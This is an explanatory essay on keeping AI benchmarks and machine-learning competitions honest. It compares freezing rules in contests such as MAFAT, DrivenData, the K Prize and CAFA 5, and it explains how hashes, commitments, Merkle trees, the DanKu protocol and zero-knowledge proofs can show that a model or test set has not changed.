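| Video Similarity, 2023 | The model and code | Entrants, plus the organiser on a sample | The model from the first phase |

The radar contest asked entrants to tell humans from animals in radar tracks. Mafat_Challenge announced in *This is a two-stage competition!* (2020) that when the public stage ended, the organisers would release the answers to the public test set and a new test set without answers. Entrants could then retrain on the enlarged data. They did not have to upload their models, and they submitted up to two final sets of predictions without seeing further scores.

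This arrangement prevented entrants from adapting to scores on the final set, but they could still adapt to its unlabelled inputs. The organisers also had no earlier model to compare with the final one. The benefit was that entrants could train on more data, which usually produces a better model. An organiser who mainly wants a good radar classifier might reasonably accept these drawbacks, but one who wants a trustworthy measurement should not.

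MAFAT's later contest, on detecting people in a room from WiFi signals, was much stricter. Entrants could choose up to two models they had already submitted in the public stage. In *Submit to private* (2022), the organisers confirmed to skaak that changing a threshold or the weighting of two combined models would break the rules. Changing a threshold, the level of confidence at which a model reports a person, requires no retraining, but it can raise the score if people are present more often in the final test than in the public one. The organisers ran the code themselves and withheld the results until they had validated every entry, according to their reply to devnikhilmishra in *2nd stage of the competition* (2022). If a team submitted more than two models, only the first two counted.

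The RSNA contest on detecting bleeding inside the skull fell between these extremes. Entrants ran their own models in the second stage but had to upload them first, according to a forum thread, *Upload fastai model to Kaggle competition*. In the thread, an entrant described an email about staying eligible for the final leaderboard. Another user replied that entrants could upload either a trained model with the code to run it, or the complete training code with its settings, provided they had fixed the random seeds.

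Uploading a trained model gives an organiser very different assurance from uploading training code. A trained model consists largely of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the same weights give almost exactly the same predictions on every run. Training code produces somewhat different weights each time unless the entrant has controlled every source of randomness, so an organiser who reruns it can usually confirm only that the method gives a similar score.

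DrivenData asked entrants in the Image Similarity Challenge to submit code but not weights. Before the final phase, an entrant with the username separate pointed out in *Do I need to submit model weights?* that a team could keep training for another week after the code deadline. Rerunning the code would not reveal this, the entrant argued, because a rerun shows only that the code can reach a comparable result. The entrant suggested collecting the weights by 19 October, starting the final phase immediately afterwards, or moving the code deadline to 26 October. DrivenData declined, saying that it had designed the contest with such issues in mind and had considered how disruptive a change would be.

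The entrant was right about what a rerun can detect. But extra training before 26 October would have been unfair to other teams without making the score misleading, because the model would have been fixed before anybody outside the organisation saw the new queries. The 48 hours after the queries were released were riskier, because entrants had the test inputs and could have adapted their models to them. Collecting the weights, or a fingerprint of them, before the release would have helped with this, whereas closing the one-week gap would not.

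One track had a partial safeguard against retraining. Entrants converted each image into 256 numbers, and the platform matched queries to reference images with similar numbers. Entrants had to submit the numbers for the million reference images with their code. A retrained model would normally produce numbers that no longer matched the submitted ones, so retraining would have ruined the entry unless the team had taken care to preserve the match.

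In 2023, DrivenData ran a successor contest on copied video and collected the models in advance. Its *Phase 2 Submission* required the final models and code to be identical to those in a chosen first-phase submission. *The 2023 Video Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (2023) explains that this rule was meant to show that the solutions were not specific to the new queries. Entrants processed all 8,015 new videos themselves, and the organisers ran the submitted model on a subset. At the permitted average of ten seconds per video, a full run would have taken about 22 hours per submission.

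Such a spot check can be powerful. If an entrant has altered a fraction f of the answers and the organiser recomputes m answers chosen at random, then

probability of catching at least one altered answer ≈ 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

If an entrant had altered 1% of their answers, recomputing 100 answers would catch the entrant about 63% of the time, and recomputing 500 would do so more than 99% of the time. These rates apply only if entrants don't know which answers the organiser will recompute and an honest rerun matches the submitted answers closely enough for an alteration to stand out.

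A model can keep learning after a submission is frozen. Under AIcrowd's *challenge rules* for a 2022 racing contest, each submitted agent could practise for an hour on an unseen track and update its model before the scored runs. Entrants froze the learning program, and the score measured how well it adapted. For ordinary prediction contests, DrivenData's *About the project* gives the useful criterion that the training code should produce the same weights if the test data is changed or removed.

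### Submitting predictions or submitting the model

Accepting predictions saves the organiser money and work, because entrants pay for the computing and deal with their own crashes. Entrants can also use any model they like, including a commercial one. But they could label the test questions by hand, and the organiser sees only the answers, not how they were produced.

When entrants submit their programs in containers, the organiser keeps the questions, knows exactly which program answered them and can impose the same time limit on everyone. The organiser also has to pay for the computing and help entrants whose containers fail. A container without a network connection cannot contact a model that a company keeps on its own servers. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the 2026 contest on visual puzzles, allows no internet access during evaluation and gives prizes only for open-source methods.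 Together, these rules exclude such closed models.

A current contest on the competition platform Codabench, AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, tries to keep control of testing without excluding models hosted by outside providers. Entrants submit code that estimates the probability that a given AI system answered a given benchmark question correctly. The Stanford organisers run the code against recorded answers that they have never released. The code may consult models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek through a controlled gateway, at the entrant's expense. The organisers block all other network traffic and reject entries that turn on a provider's web search.

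Sculley and colleagues count a question as leaked once somebody sends it over the network, so this contest leaks its questions by their rule. But the most important secret is whether each AI system got each question right, and the entrant's code never receives the result it is asked to predict. The gateway is therefore a reasonable compromise here. It would be a worse one in a contest where the outside model had to answer the secret questions, because the model's provider could keep those questions.

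The contest also has no separate development and final phases. From 1 September to 30 November 2026 it scored each submission on a fresh draw of up to 1,000 recorded responses, with a last scoring pass at the deadline and a manual review of the top entries afterwards. Fresh draws make it harder for entrants to work out the answers through repeated submissions, although draws from a limited pool will eventually overlap. They also make scores harder to compare, because entrants are scored on different draws and some may be easier than others by chance.

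Organisers can also change the task between phases. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) describes a second phase that used neural networks with a different architecture from those in the first, so entrants had to update their software and data before submitting. The announcement also set a "team freeze" for 2 October, which fixed who belonged to each team, but entrants could still change their models and submit them until 17 October.

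### Testing on data that did not exist at the freeze

Once an organiser holds a working model, the test can include questions written after the model was frozen. Sculley and colleagues call this the main method for making a competition leak-proof. Entrants can't copy these questions or adapt their models to them, because the questions don't exist until the models are final.

Some competitions use existing test inputs whose answers are not yet known. CAFA 5, a Kaggle contest on predicting what proteins do, used proteins whose sequences were known but whose functions no laboratory had yet determined. Its 1,625 teams submitted predictions, and the organisers scored them months later against newly published findings. Teams need to submit only predictions in this design, because they can't look up the answers even when they have the test inputs.

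CASP, the protein-structure prediction challenge, has worked in a similar way since 1994. Its organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have recently determined but not published, or expect to determine soon. Entrants receive each protein's amino-acid sequence and must predict its structure by a deadline. Assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results. If a laboratory already has the structure, the test depends on that laboratory keeping it private until the deadline.

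In forecasting contests, the answers used for scoring don't exist until the predicted events happen. According to HeroX, entrants in a Kaggle contest for the trading firm Optiver spent three months building models of how much share prices would fluctuate, and the organisers then scored the models on market data from the following three months. The NFL held a contest to predict how many yards running plays would gain in weeks 13 to 17 of the 2019 season, and the leaderboard changed every week as the games took place.

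The K Prize applies the same idea to programming. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, announced it in December 2024 as a version of SWE-bench on which models could not cheat. Entrants submit models, and the organisers collect new issues from GitHub, the site where programmers share code and report faults, only after submissions close. Konwinski admitted only open-source code and models with published weights, and offered a million dollars to the first model to solve more than 90% of the issues (*konwinski prize*, 2024). The first round closed in March 2025 with 616 teams. Konwinski scheduled the first prizes for 11 June, leaving about three months to collect issues and score the models (*K Prize round one closed; what's next*, 2025).

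The winner, Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, solved 7.5% of the issues and received $50,000, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools*. Around the same time, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.9%, ten times as high, according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI stopped using that test six months later, in February 2026.

Factors other than contamination may have contributed to that difference. The K Prize excluded closed models, ran its entries on Kaggle's equipment and used different issues, which may have been harder. Separating these causes would require scores for the same models on both tests, under the same settings. The result also dates from 2025, so it is weak evidence about the far more capable coding models of late 2026.

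Waiting for new data delays scoring. A model frozen in March and scored in June is already three months old, and its developer may have replaced it. Organisers also cannot get more data by working harder, because each period has only so many suitable issues, proteins or football games.

Small tests make the scores uncertain. Suppose three months yield 200 usable GitHub issues. A score of 7.5% then means 15 solved issues and has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The uncertainty also means that a model can pass a fixed prize threshold by chance. A model whose true success rate was 88% would have roughly a one-in-six chance of solving more than 90% of the 200 issues.

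The problem is worse when results depend on a common cause. One surprising week in the markets can spoil hundreds of forecasts at once. If any two results have a correlation of ρ, the standard error for n questions becomes

standard error = √( p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] )

With 500 independent questions and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 2.2 points. A correlation of 0.01 between the results on any two questions raises it to 5.5 points, about the same as with 83 independent questions. At that correlation, adding questions from the same period can never bring it below 5 points. A fair test of forecasting therefore needs questions from several separate periods, which means a longer delay.

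Some leads are large enough to survive this. The winners of the football contest, Philipp Singer and Dmitry Gordeev, led throughout, and their margin over second place was as large as the gap between second and 24th. Their win looks secure, but five weeks of games give little evidence about the order of the 23 teams behind them.

Difficulty also varies between rounds, so a rise from 7.5% to 15% would not show that models had become twice as good. The organiser can correct for this by running earlier winners on each new test, which is possible in the K Prize because entries must be open. If the organiser uses the original frozen copies, those models cannot have seen the new issues. The organiser should also check where new issues come from, because anyone can report one on GitHub, including an entrant who knows which kinds a frozen model can solve.

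### The proposal for a sealed exam

Many tasks have no natural supply of new questions. For these, people have to write fresh ones, as an international team of mathematicians did for the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a series of Kaggle contests. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose extending this approach to language models in general (LLM stands for large language model). As in the school olympiads, entrants would know the rules in advance but not the problems. Their pilot would run like this:

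1. The organisers publish the formats, time limits and scoring policy, and spend four to six weeks inviting people to propose tasks.
2. A small committee spends four weeks choosing and editing the tasks, checking them for overlap with existing data and for loopholes in the scoring. It then seals them.
3. Entrants have four to six weeks to submit a model, after which no submission may change.
4. The organisers run every entry through one harness, with the same limits, over one or two weeks.
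5. They publish the results and, two to four weeks later, the tasks, the scoring code and the harness.

The whole cycle would take about four or five months. Most unusually, the types of task would be secret too, so entrants would not know whether to expect logic problems, extracting facts from reports or something else. The secrecy addresses a weakness of GSM1k and other close copies of old tests, on which a model may do well because it was trained on the same type of question. In an ordinary research competition, by contrast, teams spend months engineering a system for one announced task.

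However, the committee would seal the tasks before the call for submissions opens, and so before the models are frozen. For at least four weeks, the result would depend on the committee and the people who proposed tasks keeping them secret. The K Prize avoids that risk by collecting its test after the models are frozen. Cruz and Aji would restrict access, bar task writers from entering the same round, and publish a fingerprint of the sealed tasks, which would reveal later changes but not a leak.

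Nobody has yet tested the protocol, and Cruz and Aji say their evidence shows only that the problems are real. They acknowledge that new tasks may resemble something in the training data, that the harness may contain errors, and that an event without a reputation may struggle to attract good tasks. A committee would have to manage conflicts of interest and corrections, and could fail at either. Large computing requirements could favour wealthy teams.

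In a sealed exam, a bad harness setting, like the one that cut off Soofi S's mathematics answers, would affect every entrant at once. Cruz and Aji would freeze the settings in advance, disclose any fault and rerun all entries after a correction. That is fair as long as the organisers correct only clear malfunctions and do not revise debatable settings after seeing who benefits.

They cite GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version of the school mathematics test GSM8K, as evidence that evaluation choices change rankings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made equal numbers of errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected version. This is a strong argument for checking questions and answers carefully, but it does not support using a single harness, which would have marked both models against the same faulty answers. Keeping the test secret may make such faults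 more likely to remain when models are tested, because fewer people can look for them.

A pilot's overall score would also be imprecise because it would cover few tasks, however many questions it had. Cruz and Aji suggest 5 to 10 tasks with 100 to 500 questions each and an overall score that averages the tasks. If a model's true accuracy varies between task types with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average over eight randomly chosen tasks has a standard error of 15/√8, or 5.3 points, even with unlimited questions in each. Cruz and Aji recommend reporting results task by task and treating any overall ranking as a snapshot, which seems right with so few tasks.

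Closed models would take part through a closed endpoint, which the organisers could query over the network without ever holding the model's weights. The company would name a version and promise not to change it during the test. The harness would repeat some questions to detect changes, but a model whose answers are partly random can answer a repeated question differently without having changed. A company could also secretly pass every question to a stronger system and still give consistent answers. Cruz and Aji concede that their safeguards can't detect this, and would report closed models separately, as results with lower assurance.

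### Are competitions the best standard of rigour?

Sculley and colleagues argue more broadly that competitions should be the "gold standard" for testing generative AI. Their main reason is that researchers normally test models on a fixed benchmark one after another, and by the time they test each new model, more people have discussed, copied and trained on the questions. A competition instead tests hundreds or thousands of models on the same new questions at once. Nobody can rerun that comparison later under the same conditions, because the questions are then public. Sculley and colleagues accept this limitation and want researchers to repeat the procedure with new questions.

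That argument is sound, and the K Prize and CAFA 5 show that organisers can put it into practice. But the paper's examples show that competitions can leak information by accident. In a contest on advertising fraud, the organisers accidentally sorted the data so that, among events with the same timestamp, positive labels came after negative ones. In another, on predicting how long AI programs take to run, they shuffled two groups of data with the same random seed, and teams found that the order of one group helped them with the other. Sculley and colleagues reply that large numbers of entrants find such leaks quickly. This is true of data that entrants can examine during development, but in a sealed final test, nobody outside can find a leak until the organiser has announced the ranking.

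They all worked at Kaggle, which Google owns, so they had an interest in the conclusion. Their evidence that competitions produce useful models includes a contest on the stability of mRNA vaccines. Entrants improved predictions by 25% in four weeks, and their solutions also worked on molecules longer than those in the contest. The result is impressive, but a single success chosen by the platform doesn't show how often contests succeed.

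The cost of a competition is easier to justify for a major question than for routine testing. Organisers have to pay for computing, staff, usually prizes, and new data for every round. A company that releases a new model every few weeks will not wait for an annual contest. Sculley and colleagues answer the objection that deadlines exclude valuable work by saying that combining the submissions in a contest rarely beats the best ones by much. They infer that entrants have extracted nearly all the available signal. The small gain could equally mean that the entrants used similar methods, and it can't show what a late or ineligible model would have scored.

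A hospital can learn more about a medical task from a contest on that task alone than from a general benchmark. But the winner may have been built for that contest and be useless for anything else, so its result is weak evidence about general-purpose models. Sculley and colleagues recommend analysing many competitions together, as medical researchers combine trials. This would measure general ability only if the same models entered many of the contests, and at present each contest mostly attracts its own specialised entries.

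The exclusion of closed models is the most serious limitation for anyone choosing a product. Under the rules of the K Prize or ARC Prize, the winner is the best open system that fits the organiser's hardware, and it may perform much worse than the best system on sale. Sculley and colleagues suggest that companies agree on a common standard against collecting or training on evaluation data. This would make it safer to send test questions to a closed model, but the organiser would still have to trust the company not to have changed the model since the freeze.

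## Using a hash to show that a model or test set has not changed

An organiser can enforce a freeze by collecting every model before releasing the test data, but some entrants will refuse to hand over their weights. They can instead publish a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model file, which commits them to that model without revealing it. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one.

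### Hashes, nonces and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used standard, gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always has the same hash, and even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one.

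Take a toy model that multiplies its input by a single weight, and store that weight as a text file containing one digit:

| Weight in the file | Start of the file's SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| 2 | d4735e3a265e16ee |
| 3 | 4e07408562bedb8b |

An entrant who published the first hash could not later present the model with weight 3 as the original. The same check would detect a change to one weight among billions, but a mismatch does not show how much has changed. Even an extra line break after the digit would produce a new hash, so entrants have to keep the exact file they hashed.

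The toy model's file has only ten possible contents, so anyone could hash all ten and find the secret weight. Entrants prevent this by adding a nonce, a long random number, to the file before hashing it. The weights of a real model are hard to guess even without a nonce, but test answers may not be. A test of ten questions with four options each has about a million possible answer lists, and a laptop can hash them all within seconds.

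A hash of a file with a nonce is a simple form of commitment, a published value that binds its maker to a hidden file. If m is the file, r is the nonce and ‖ means joining the two, the commitment is

C = Hash( m ‖ r )

To open the commitment, its maker reveals m and r, and anyone can recompute C. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) requires any such scheme to be hiding, meaning that C reveals nothing about m, and binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly open the same C to two different files. The nonce makes the scheme hiding, and the strength of the hash function makes it binding.

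A 2007 prank showed how a weak hash function can be exploited. In *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) announced that a PlayStation 3 had correctly predicted the result. They kept the prediction secret but published its hash, made with an older function called MD5. They had actually prepared 12 predictions with the same hash, so they could reveal the right one after the election, as CWI's *PlayStation 3 used to predict next US president* explains. The PlayStation could produce files with matching hashes in under two days. They wanted to persuade people to stop using MD5.

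An entrant could use the same trick to prepare 12 models that share one MD5 hash, then reveal whichever scored best. Organisers should therefore specify a hash function, such as SHA-256, for which nobody has found two different files with the same hash.

### Committing to a model before the test

In a competition where entrants run their own models, the procedure would be:

1. The entrant puts the model's weights, code and settings into one file, along with a nonce and the entrant's name.
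2. The entrant computes the file's hash and publishes it through a service that records the time.
3. After the deadline for hashes, the organiser releases the test data. The entrant runs the model and submits its predictions.
4. The entrant releases the file, and anyone can check it against the published hash.
5. The organiser reruns the model to confirm that it produces the submitted predictions.

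The rerun is essential because a matching hash shows that the file existed before the test, but not that the entrant used it to make the predictions. The file has to include the settings so that the freeze covers them too, as it did in MAFAT's WiFi contest.

The time has to come from someone other than the entrant, who could set their computer's clock to any date. The organiser's log is enough if everyone trusts the organiser. Otherwise, an independent service can sign the hash together with the time, or the entrant can record the hash on a public blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain. *A Unified Analytical Framework for Trustable Machine Learning and Automation* (Wang, 2019) describes how Bitcoin's network links its records in a chain of hashes, so that changing an old record would require redoing a large amount of computation.

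A timestamp shows only that a file existed by a certain time, so the organiser also needs a reliable record of when the test data was released. If a few entrants received the data early, a hash timestamped the day before the official release would not show that they had fixed their models before seeing it.

*The AudioMOS Challenge 2025* (2025) describes a contest in which entrants predicted listeners' ratings of audio clips. Entrants received the test clips on 28 May and had until 4 June to submit their final predictions. In that week they could have adapted their models to the clips, or listened to the clips and rated them by hand. The organisers could have detected either if they had collected hashes of the models before 28 May and later rerun the leading ones.

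### Committing to the test set and scoring code

Entrants also have to trust the organiser, who could drop awkward questions, accept different answers or change a time limit after seeing the results. The organiser can rule out secret changes by hashing the test set, scoring code and harness settings together with a nonce, and publishing the hash before entrants submit their models. After the competition, the organiser releases the files and the nonce so that anyone can check them against the hash.

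Cruz and Aji suggest hashing an encrypted archive of their sealed exam's tasks and scoring code. With some encryption methods, however, a dishonest organiser can prepare an archive that decrypts to different tests with different keys. Hashing the unencrypted files with a nonce avoids this problem.

*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) presents PeerBench, a prototype platform where contributors write private tests for language models. Each contributor commits to a test and its scoring function together. While a test is in use, reviewers see small random parts of it and compare them with the commitment. When the platform retires the test, it publishes everything, including the models' answers, so anyone can check the files against the commitment and recalculate the scores.

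A single hash of the whole test would not allow that partial check, because a reviewer would need every question to recompute it. The usual solution is a Merkle tree. The contributor hashes each question with its own nonce, then hashes the results in pairs, and keeps combining pairs until one hash, the Merkle root, remains. For a test of 1,024 questions, the contributor can prove that one question belongs to it by revealing that question, its nonce and ten other hashes.

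An organiser who has committed to a test can still correct mistakes in it openly. Readers can then compare the committed code with the corrected version and see which entrants gained from the change.

*Benchmarking is Broken* points out that people who write a test after a model appears can choose questions that favour or handicap it, which is a reason for the organiser to commit to the questions first. But questions that already exist can leak, so the K Prize collects its programming issues only after the freeze. An organiser who collects questions this late can still commit in advance to the scoring code and to an exact rule for collecting them, such as using every issue reported in certain projects between two dates.

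### The DanKu protocol

Kurtulmus and Daniel (2018), in *Trustless Machine Learning Contracts*, combined these ideas in a competition where the organiser and the entrants don't need to trust each other. Their protocol, DanKu, runs on Ethereum, a blockchain that can also run programs. Such a program, called a smart contract, can hold money and pay it out automatically. The competition has seven steps:

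1. The organiser divides the whole dataset into groups, ideally of five examples each, adds a different nonce to each group and hashes it. A dataset of 100 examples gives 20 hashes. The organiser records the hashes in the contract, deposits the reward and sets the deadlines.
2. The contract splits the groups at random, by default with 80% for training and 20% for testing. Its random numbers come from the hashes of recent blocks, the batches in which Ethereum records transactions.
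3. The organiser reveals the training groups and their nonces, and the contract checks them against the recorded hashes.
4. Entrants train their models and submit the weights, the model's design and an address for payment.
5. The organiser reveals the test groups and nonces. The contract checks them and accepts no more models.
6. Entrants ask the contract to score their models, and it keeps track of the best.
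7. Anyone can then trigger the payment. The reward goes to the best model's owner, or back to the organiser if no model met the stated standard.

| Feature | Threat it answers |
|---|---|
| Reward deposited in advance | The organiser refuses to pay |
| A nonce in each group | Entrants work out the test data from the hashes |
| Random split | The organiser fills the test set with fake or unusual examples |
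| Test data revealed after submission | Entrants train on the test data |
| Hash check on revealed data | The organiser swaps the test data after seeing the models |
| Models scored one at a time | A flood of entries exceeds Ethereum's limit on computing per transaction |

Kurtulmus and Daniel changed several of these features after finding faults. The first version had no nonces, so entrants could have used precomputed tables of hashes to recover the data. It also took its randomness from only the latest block, so an organiser who helped to produce Ethereum's blocks could have influenced the split, or discarded a block that produced a split they didn't want.

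The revised contract uses several blocks, and the organiser has to trigger the split within five blocks, or about a minute, of recording the hashes. That still allows up to five attempts, because the organiser can wait for another block. Kurtulmus and Daniel calculate the chance that one of the five attempts produces one particular ideal split as

P = 5 / (number of possible splits)

With 10 groups there are 45 possible splits, which gives 11%. With 20 groups there are 4,845, which gives 0.1%.

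Rigging is easier than these figures suggest, because a dishonest organiser doesn't need the ideal split. Suppose 4 of the 20 groups contain fake data. The chance that at least two of them land among the four test groups, making at least half the test fake, is 16% for one split and about 59% for at least one of five independent attempts. Kurtulmus and Daniel also let the organiser cancel the contract and recover the reward at any time before revealing the training data. An organiser who disliked the split could cancel and start again, although the cancelled contracts would remain on the public record. It would be much safer to allow only one attempt and use a source of randomness that the organiser cannot see before committing to it.

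If the organiser never reveals the test data, entrants can have their models scored on the training data instead. Kurtulmus and Daniel call this "far from ideal" but want entrants to get paid. It protects the payment but makes the scores unreliable, because a model that has memorised the training set would win. The organiser has some reason to avoid this, since the reward would then probably buy a useless model.

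A more serious weakness of the design is that everyone can see the submitted models. A rival can download the best one, train it a little further and submit the result before the deadline. If two entrants submit the same solution, the contract pays the earlier one, but this rule doesn't help against a copy that scores slightly higher.

Committing first and revealing later solves this problem. Entrants would submit only hashes by the deadline and reveal their models in a second period. By the time anyone could see a rival's model, the contract would no longer accept new hashes. Entrants should reveal their models before the organiser reveals the test data, so that nobody can score several models privately and reveal only the best.

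BlockZero uses this two-stage approach. It is a project on Bittensor, a network that pays participants in cryptocurrency for machine-learning work. According to BlockZero's *Signed Messages*, participants record the SHA-256 hash of a trained model on the blockchain and later provide a link to the model. Validators download it, recompute the hash and reject the model if the hashes differ.

BlockZero says this makes it "cryptographically impossible" for participants to see a rival's model and then submit a better one. But in its published steps, participants hash only the model, without its owner's identity. A participant could record a rival's hash as their own, wait for the model to appear and submit the identical file, which would match the hash. The blockchain would show who recorded the hash first, but the listed checks don't cover this. If each participant added their identity to the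 file before hashing it, a copied hash would be useless, because the matching file would contain the rival's identity.

Another Bittensor contest allows copying but limits the reward for it. Macrocosmos' *LLM pretraining* (2024) describes how participants record a model's hash and publish the model itself. A newer model has to beat an older one by a set margin, so a trivially altered copy earns little. This suits a project in which participants are meant to build on each other's work, but the organizers of a benchmark that ranks teams need to know who built each model.

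DanKu is practical only for small models and datasets. Storing the 11.6 megabytes of MNIST on Ethereum would have cost about $302,500 at January 2018 prices. At the same rate per byte, a hash would have cost less than a dollar, so keeping the data elsewhere and recording only the hashes is much cheaper.

### What a matching hash leaves open

An entrant can put the test answers in a model, hash it and later reveal the model, and the hash will still match. Macrocosmos expects participants to train on the public collection of web text that supplies its test data. It draws a random sample for each evaluation and relies on the collection being too large to memorise. A hash can help to rule out exposure to the test questions if they did not exist when the entrant published the hash, but not if they were already online.

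A developer can also provide evidence about the training data. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a protocol that takes two kinds of fingerprint from the data during training. A secure hash commits to the data, using secret material that the trainer never sees, and a simpler rolling hash makes it possible to look for matching passages. The rolling hash treats each run of L tokens as the digits of a large number and keeps the remainder after division by a prime p:

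H = ( d₁aᴸ⁻¹ + d₂aᴸ⁻² + … + d_L ) mod p

Here each d is the number that represents a token, and a is a fixed base. With a = 10 and p = 97, the tokens 4, 7, 2 give 472 mod 97 = 84. Moving one token along to 7, 2, 5 gives 725 mod 97 = 46. The program can calculate this from the previous value by removing the 4 and adding the 5, so it can check every position in a long text quickly. An investigator can fingerprint the test questions the same way and look for matches. Like the n-gram searches that developers already use, this finds copied text but misses reworded questions.

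Hashes also do not show how many models an entrant has committed to. Someone could publish 50 hashes under different names, wait for the test data, score all 50 models and reveal only the best. This would inflate the result in the same way as private testing on Chatbot Arena. The hiding property makes this harder to detect, because 50 hashes from one team look like 50 hashes from different teams.

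The organiser can allow one hash per verified entrant, require entrants to open every commitment, and publish all the scores. It could also take a deposit for each commitment and keep the deposit if the entrant doesn't open that commitment. A team that opened only one of its 50 commitments would then lose 49 deposits. *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes deposits to discourage people from acting as several evaluators at once. *TRUST* (2026) proposes a blockchain leaderboard from which nobody can delete a score. Such a record would reveal repeated official attempts, but not tests that an entrant ran privately.

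*FLMNet* (2026), a paper on predicting clicks, describes how a research team can apply similar controls to its own work. The team fixed a list of trained models before testing and reported the results for all of them. Before each test, its software recalculated the model's validation score and required it to match the recorded value to within 0.000002. The software then wrote a receipt and blocked further tests of that model. The team acknowledges that the software cannot detect a test whose results go to a different folder. Comparing validation scores is also a weaker check than comparing hashes, because two different models can have almost the same score.

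Even an unchanged model may not give identical outputs when rerun. Computers round fractions, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the last digit. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different processors may add the same numbers in different orders. The effect is usually negligible, but it can change a language model's choice between two almost equally likely words, and then all the text after that word may differ. Many language models also choose words partly at random.

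Entrants can reduce these differences by including the random seeds and exact software versions in the hashed file and naming the hardware. The organiser should decide before the test how large a difference to accept. Cruz and Aji propose either turning off random word choice or fixing the number of runs and the method of combining their results. DanKu largely avoids the problem because Ethereum's programs use only whole numbers, so every computer gets the same result. However, this severely restricts the models entrants can use.

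A hash alone provides little assurance about a model behind a closed endpoint. The company can publish the hash of one model and answer the organiser's questions with another, and nobody outside can compare the two. Openly available models allow a better check, because outsiders can recompute a model's work only if they have its weights. The Bittensor service engy, which runs such models for customers, publishes a Merkle root of each model's weights and attaches a short fingerprint of the model's internal calculations to every response. It says it is introducing random audits that recompute parts of the work from the published weights.

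Special hardware can partly fill this gap. Weng, Weng and colleagues (2020) designed a marketplace, *Golden Grain*, where sellers load a model into a protected area of their own computer's processor and commit to it before receiving the test examples. The hardware then provides evidence that the committed model produced the results. They acknowledge that attackers have found ways to extract secrets from such hardware or return it to an earlier state. Cryptographic proofs can also link a secret model's hash to its answers, as *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) proposes.

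### Competitions that require hashes

Few mainstream competitions seem to require entrants to publish hashes. Organisers more often collect the models and run them. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), for example, runs submissions on its own servers with no internet connection. An organiser who holds every model gains little from a hash, except as evidence if an entrant later disputes which version the organiser tested.

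The contests that do require commitments are mostly on blockchain networks, where participants compete for money and often don't know each other. BlockZero and the Macrocosmos contest are two examples. A third, Bittensor Subnet 47, requires participants to commit to their model and its recorded outputs before they know which outputs the validators will check. The validators sample 320 of 10,000 records. If 1% of the records were false, the sample would include at least one false record about 96% of the time.

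Hashes would be most useful in competitions where entrants run their own models and receive the test questions before submitting predictions, as in AudioMOS and Facebook's Image Similarity Challenge. Each team would need only a few minutes to publish a hash. The organisers would have more work, because they would have to obtain and rerun at least the winning models.

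## Proving a score for a model that stays secret

A company that sells access to a language model usually keeps the weights on its own servers and won't give them to a benchmark organiser to run. Publishing a hash of the weights doesn't show that those weights produced the answers. Outsiders want to know that one fixed model produced the score and that customers get the same model afterwards.

Companies have reasons to give customers something other than the model they advertised. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists savings that customers could hardly notice: a company could answer with a smaller model when its servers are busy, store the weights less precisely, skip some layers or reuse an old answer to a similar question. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, by Tobin South and colleagues, describes a "Volkswagen scenario", in which a vendor tunes a model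 for safety, reports the safety results and then sells the untuned version because it performs better.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a benchmark, the statement would be "I know weights with this hash, and a model with those weights gives answer y to question x." The company that owns the model is the prover, and anyone can be the verifier. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) gives three requirements for such a proof: an honest proof always passes, a prover with realistic computing power cannot make a false one pass, and the verifier learns nothing about the weights beyond what the answer itself reveals. The paper's proofs are also short, and verifiers can check them without contacting the company.

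The prover first writes the model's calculation as a long table of simple steps. Suppose there are only two, 2 × 3 = 6 and 4 × 5 = 20. Call them row 0 and row 1, and draw a straight line through the two values in each column:

A(X) = 2 + 2X, B(X) = 3 + 2X, C(X) = 6 + 14X

Multiplying the first two and subtracting the third gives

A(X) · B(X) − C(X) = 4 · X(X − 1)

The right-hand side is zero at X = 0 and X = 1, so both multiplications are correct. The prover states the multiplier, here 4, and the verifier tests the equation at a random number. At X = 10, the left side is 22 × 23 − 146 = 360, and the right side is 4 × 10 × 9 = 360. If the prover had claimed that 4 × 5 = 21, the left side would be 350 and the test would fail. Any other multiplier would also fail the test, except at one or two values of X.

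A single random test works even for a real table with millions of rows, because two different polynomials can agree at only a limited number of points. Kang and colleagues' system chooses from roughly 10⁷⁶ numbers, so a false claim has practically no chance of passing. The prover has to commit to the columns before learning which number the verifier will test, for the same reason that an entrant has to fix a model before seeing the test questions. Software usually derives the number from a hash of those commitments, so the two sides don't need to be online at the same time. Zero-knowledge systems also mix random values into the columns so that the test results reveal nothing about the weights.

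These equations use whole numbers, but language models normally calculate with rounded fractions. The company therefore has to convert its model to a whole-number version, and the proof applies only to that version.

### From one answer to a benchmark score

South and colleagues turned proofs of single answers into proofs of benchmark scores:

1. The company converts its model into a set of equations and produces two keys, a large one for making proofs and a small public one for checking them.
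2. It runs the model on a labelled test set and makes a proof for each answer. Every proof includes the hash of the weights.
3. It combines the proofs and publishes the result as a claim that the model with this hash achieved this score on this dataset.
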